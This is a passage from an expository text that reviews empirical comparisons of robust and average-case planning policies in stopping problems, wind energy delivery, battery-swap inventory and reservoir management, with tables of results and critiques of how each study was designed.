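Iyengar tested the policies with plentiful data on stopping problems, in which a decision-maker either stops and collects a reward or incurs a penalty for continuing while the state changes at random. For a problem with 100 states, Iyengar generated the true transition probabilities at random, simulated a million steps and estimated the probabilities from the simulation. In three runs, the robust policy with 95% confidence sets earned about 15% less expected reward than the average-case policy under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case reward was more than two and a half times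 as high.

Iyengar measured the loss under the distribution that the average-case policy was optimized for, and the gain over the set of distributions that the robust policy was optimized for. Iyengar knew the true probabilities but didn't report how the policies performed under them. With about 10,000 observations per state, the estimates were probably close to the truth, so I expect most of the 15% loss would remain under the true probabilities. The paper describes the experiments as preliminary.

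Hanasusanto and Kuhn tested their method on later data. To estimate tomorrow's distribution, their average-case policy gives each past day a weight $q_i$ according to how closely it resembles today. The robust version lets nature replace these with any weights $p_i$ that satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{p_i} \le \gamma.$$

In one test, a wind energy producer promises hourly deliveries a day ahead and pays twice the day's price for any shortfall. Three storage devices help cover the gaps. Hanasusanto and Kuhn built the policies from 260 weeks of data and tested them on the next 260. They also compared them with a naive rule that promises the previous day's wind output. The table gives weekly profits in thousands of dollars.

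| Site | Measure | Naive rule | Average-case | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Mean | 404 | 470 | 755 |
| North Carolina | 10th percentile | 52 | −146 | 181 |
| North Carolina | Worst week | −1,122 | −2,267 | 48 |
| Ohio | Mean | 275 | 410 | 551 |
| Ohio | 10th percentile | 15 | 12 | 140 |
| Ohio | Worst week | −1,207 | −2,132 | 28 |

The robust policy does better on every measure in the table, including the mean, and never loses money in a week. A second test, which tracked the S&P 500 stock index with a portfolio of four other indices, gave a similar result. It used 80 months of data to build the policies and 192 to test them. The robust policy cut the average monthly error, a sum of squared deviations, by almost three quarters and the largest monthly error by 88%. The test months run from about the end of 1997 to early 2013 and include the 2008 crash, so this result reflects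 changed conditions as well as the short record used to build the policies.

These are the strongest results for robust planning in any of the tests, but two features of the design make them hard to generalise. Hanasusanto and Kuhn set $\gamma$ to 10 for the index and 1 for wind without explaining the choice, although they note that it could be chosen by cross-validation on the training data. Both sets are also very large. If nature raises one day's weight from nearly zero to $p$ and shrinks the others in proportion, the sum above is about $1/(1-p) - 1$. Nature can therefore give a single past day a weight of up to $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is 91% for the index and 50% for wind. A planner who derived the radius from a confidence level would rarely choose one this large.

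The average-case policy was also a weak baseline. Its worst week in the wind test was about twice as bad as the naive rule's. An average-case policy with steadier estimates might have narrowed the gap with the robust policy without assuming an adversary.

*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (Leng, Long and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of the record. Its example is a station that swaps drivers' empty batteries for charged ones. The station can order charged batteries from a central depot or wait for its own chargers to recharge the empty ones. The robust policy uses only the latest demand, which it takes as the mean demand for the next period. Nature may choose any distribution that has this mean and keeps demand between zero and the station's capacity.

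They compared it with several policies, including a dynamic program fitted to past demand and a plan that assumes future demand will equal the latest demand. The table gives mean costs per period for a station with a capacity of 25. The first column shows the approximate standard deviation of the next period's demand when its mean is 10.

| Spread of demand | Robust | Point forecast | Fitted, 24 observations | Fitted, 96 observations |
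|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 910.6 | 913.2 | 946.6 | 915.1 |
| 7.1 | 850.0 | 852.8 | 884.7 | 856.8 |
| 4.1 | 789.2 | 775.2 | 795.1 | 777.5 |

With widely spread demand and 24 observations, the robust policy costs almost 4% less than the fitted one. With 96 observations, the saving falls to less than 1%. When demand is more predictable, the fitted policy is cheaper with 48 or more observations.

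The point forecast ignores uncertainty, yet it comes within about 0.3% of the robust policy in the first two rows and beats it in the third. Most of the robust policy's lead over the fitted one therefore comes from following the latest demand without estimating a distribution, and planning for the worst case adds little.

The widest demand spread also suits the robust model. A standard deviation of 11.5 is close to 12.2, the largest possible for a mean of 10 and a capacity of 25, so demand is nearly always close to zero or to capacity. In a single period, nature would put all the probability on those two extremes. Leng and colleagues also kept only cost parameters that meet the conditions for their explicit robust policy to be optimal. Despite its lower costs, the robust policy didn't consistently meet a larger share of demand than the others.

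### When the future departs from the past

Affognon and colleagues tested robust policies against a change in climate on a synthetic reservoir that replaces expensive thermal power. Their robust policies use the Kullback-Leibler penalty, and a larger weight $\alpha$ makes them more cautious. They built every policy from the nominal inflow model, then simulated 3,000 inflow paths from that model and 3,000 more with the average dry-season inflow 40% lower. The table shows how yearly costs changed relative to the average-case policy.

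| Inflows in the test | Weight $\alpha$ | Mean | Worst tenth of years | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the nominal model | 2 | +0.2% | −4.2% | −2.4% |
| As in the nominal model | 5 | +4.6% | −11.2% | −6.8% |
| Drier dry season | 2 | −1.2% | −4.0% | −2.7% |
| Drier dry season | 5 | −0.4% | −11.5% | −6.1% |

The first two rows measure how much robustness adds to cost, with hardly any estimation error, because the policies come from the same inflow model as the test. The mild version adds almost nothing. The strong version raises the mean cost by only 4.6%, because savings in the worst years offset much of the extra cost in the others. For the 90% of years with the lowest costs, the reported averages imply an increase of about 16%.

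When the dry season is drier than planned, the robust policies no longer have a higher mean cost. The strong version's mean cost is 0.4% lower, but this saving is too small to distinguish from zero. The robust policies still protect against bad years by valuing stored water more highly in the weeks before the dry season, when the manager can still save it. Extra caution makes less difference once a drought has begun.

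This test changes the climate in the way the robust policies are designed to handle. A wetter dry season would have made the extra stored water less useful, and the premium would probably have grown. Affognon and colleagues present the reservoir as a benchmark for methods and do not calibrate it to a real river.

Leng and colleagues fitted the data-driven policies to 48 observations and then changed the demand process in several directions. When demand became more spread out, the robust policy remained the cheapest, costing 892.5 per period compared with 909.3 for the fitted dynamic program. The point-forecast policy was cheapest when demand became much more predictable.

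The robust policy lost most clearly when demand stopped depending on its latest value. It then cost 869.8 per period, compared with 848.9 for a dynamic program that treats each period's demand as an independent draw. Every distribution in the robust policy's set still had the latest demand as its mean, so letting nature choose the distribution's shape did not protect against the error in the mean.

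Kim, Kim and Reed (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reservoir Operations with Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, tested monthly release rules for the Boryeong Dam in South Korea. They compared ordinary stochastic dynamic programming with two robust versions. One builds robustness into the constraints, so the rules remain feasible as inflows vary, and the other builds it into the objective, so performance remains good. They simulated all three under a broader range of inflow scenarios. The measures included how often the dam failed to meet its targets, how quickly it recovered, how severe the failures were, and regret.

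The version with a robust objective gave better outcomes under extreme climate conditions. This is a more demanding test than a replay of the historical record, but "robust" here means satisfactory over a wide range of conditions, which is a weaker goal than making the worst case as good as possible. The result also does not show how much performance the manager would give up in ordinary years.

### Linear decision rules

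Some robust planners avoid the recursion by restricting the form of the policy. A *linear decision rule* makes each decision a constant plus a weighted sum of the disturbances so far:

$$u_t = a_t + \sum_{s<t} b_{ts}\, w_s.$$

The planner chooses the numbers $a_t$ and $b_{ts}$ before the first period. If every $b_{ts}$ is zero, the rule is a fixed schedule. Otherwise the decisions change with events, but only in proportion to them.

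This form makes the worst case easy to compute. Suppose each inflow $w_s$ lies within $r_s$ of a midpoint $m_s$, and the release must never exceed $\bar u$. The release is largest when every inflow lies at whichever end of its range raises it, so the limit holds for all possible inflows exactly when

$$a_t + \sum_{s<t} b_{ts}\, m_s + \sum_{s<t} |b_{ts}|\, r_s \;\le\; \bar u.$$

A single inequality replaces infinitely many, and a linear program can handle it. The number of unknowns also stays manageable. Over twelve months, one reservoir requires 78 unknowns. Ten reservoirs, each reacting to the past inflows of all ten, require 6,720, whereas a table with 100 levels per reservoir needs $10^{20}$ entries.

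In the small reservoir example, a linear rule can match the robust policy's worst-case guarantee but do worse in a milder case. Suppose the reservoir starts full and the manager releases one unit in the first season and $1 + w_1/2$ units in the second, where $w_1$ is the first inflow and fractional releases are possible. The second release is then one unit after a drought and two after a flood. The worst total cost is 2, the same as for the robust policy, while the best fixed schedule can cost 4. But after an inflow of 1, the rule releases only one and a half units from a full reservoir. A flood then spills half a unit at a cost of 1, which the robust policy avoids by releasing everything.

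Dimitris Bertsimas, Dan Iancu and Pablo Parrilo proved in 2010 that linear rules achieve the best possible guarantee in a class of inventory problems. There must be a single stock, and each period's demand must lie in its own interval, whatever happened before. Ordering costs must be proportional to the amount ordered, while the costs of holding stock or running short may be any convex function. Orders may have upper and lower limits. The proof does not cover problems with a fixed charge per order or a second stock linked to the first. Linear rules cannot reproduce some policies, such as the two-threshold halibut policy.

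In *Robust stochastic optimization for reservoir operation* (2015), Pan, Housh and colleagues extended linear rules to hydropower, where the objective is nonlinear. Their method divides the range of each uncertain inflow into segments, and adding segments makes the approximation more accurate. They compared it with sampling stochastic dynamic programming, which uses historical inflow sequences instead of a fitted distribution.

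For a single reservoir, the robust and sampling methods did equally well on the historical inflows, and the robust method did better on artificial inflows with the same means and covariances. The sampling method had an advantage on the historical inflows because its policy was derived from them. Its weaker performance on the artificial inflows suggests that it had fitted chance features of the historical record. Because these inflows kept the historical means and covariances, the test covers only a similar climate, and a drier one could change the ranking. Pan and colleagues report similar results for a system of several reservoirs that also supplies water.

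### Comparisons with current practice

In *Sustainable Management of a Water Reservoir System Facing Climate Uncertainty*, Caro, Glanzer and Rajaram (2024) compared a robust policy with the current one for the reservoirs of California's Sacramento River Basin, with nature choosing adverse inflow distributions. They divide time into cycles that end whenever all the reservoirs are full at once. The robust policy reduced the average shortage cost per cycle by 40% relative to the current policy and came within 3% to 15% of the best possible result.

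The 40% combines the benefit of optimising the releases with the benefit of planning for adverse inflows. Comparing the robust policy with an average-case policy built from the same model would separate the two. In the halibut model, where such a comparison is possible, almost all of the gain over past practice came from optimisation itself.

Most of these tests also involve losses that later gains can offset, such as a wind producer's bad week, so the mean is a sensible measure. It is less suitable when a loss can't be made up later, as when a town runs out of drinking water.

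Cuvelier, Archambeau and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Between Robust and Stochastic Optimisation for Long-term Reservoir Management Under Uncertainty*, studied this problem at the Eupen dam in eastern Belgium. A *rule curve* gives the lowest water level the operator may allow at each time of year. This level must leave enough water to supply the area for two years from the start of a drought. The current curve dates from the 1980s and assumes that every month will be as dry as the driest such month on record. It is therefore already a worst-case rule, and a pessimistic one, since it can combine the driest January and the driest February even if they came from different years.

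The study used inflow records from 1992 to 2015 to compute new curves in three ways. The first covers every run of consecutive years in the record, and the second covers every combination of years, in any order. The third, which the study calls robust, assumes that inflow is always at the lower end of a confidence interval for that time of year. The study describes the first two as stochastic, but both curves must be high enough for every scenario they cover. It therefore compares several forms of worst-case planning and has no average-case policy.

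Cuvelier and colleagues put the curves on one scale by matching each to the closest robust curve. The curve from consecutive years corresponds to a confidence level of about 96.5%, the current curve to 97.5%, and the curve from all combinations to 98%. At 99%, there is too little water for any curve to guarantee the supply. At some times of year all the new curves lie below the current one, which would free water for hydropower. One model, however, keeps the level slightly higher for about a third of the year. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that planning for all combinations of years, or using the robust method, might make the supply safer.

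That conclusion is surprising at first. No combination of years can have a drier month than the driest on record, so the current curve should be the most cautious if it used the same data. Something besides the method has probably changed since the 1980s, such as the inflows or the demand for water. Updating the inputs may matter as much here as choosing between robust and stochastic planning.

The study also shows why planning for the driest year isn't enough. Of the 22 scenarios made from consecutive years, nine determine the curve, and these have a higher average inflow than the other 13. The nine tend to include a very dry month.

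The confidence levels describe the inflow at one time of year, while the robust scenario assumes low inflow throughout, so they are not probabilities that the supply will last. Cuvelier and colleagues also call their calculation of the intervals crude. They didn't test the curves on years left out of the calculation, but such a test could have revealed little, because half of the record contains only about five separate two-year periods. If the periods are independent, a curve that fails in 2% of them would have a 90% chance of passing all five, and one that fails in 10% would still have a 59% chance.
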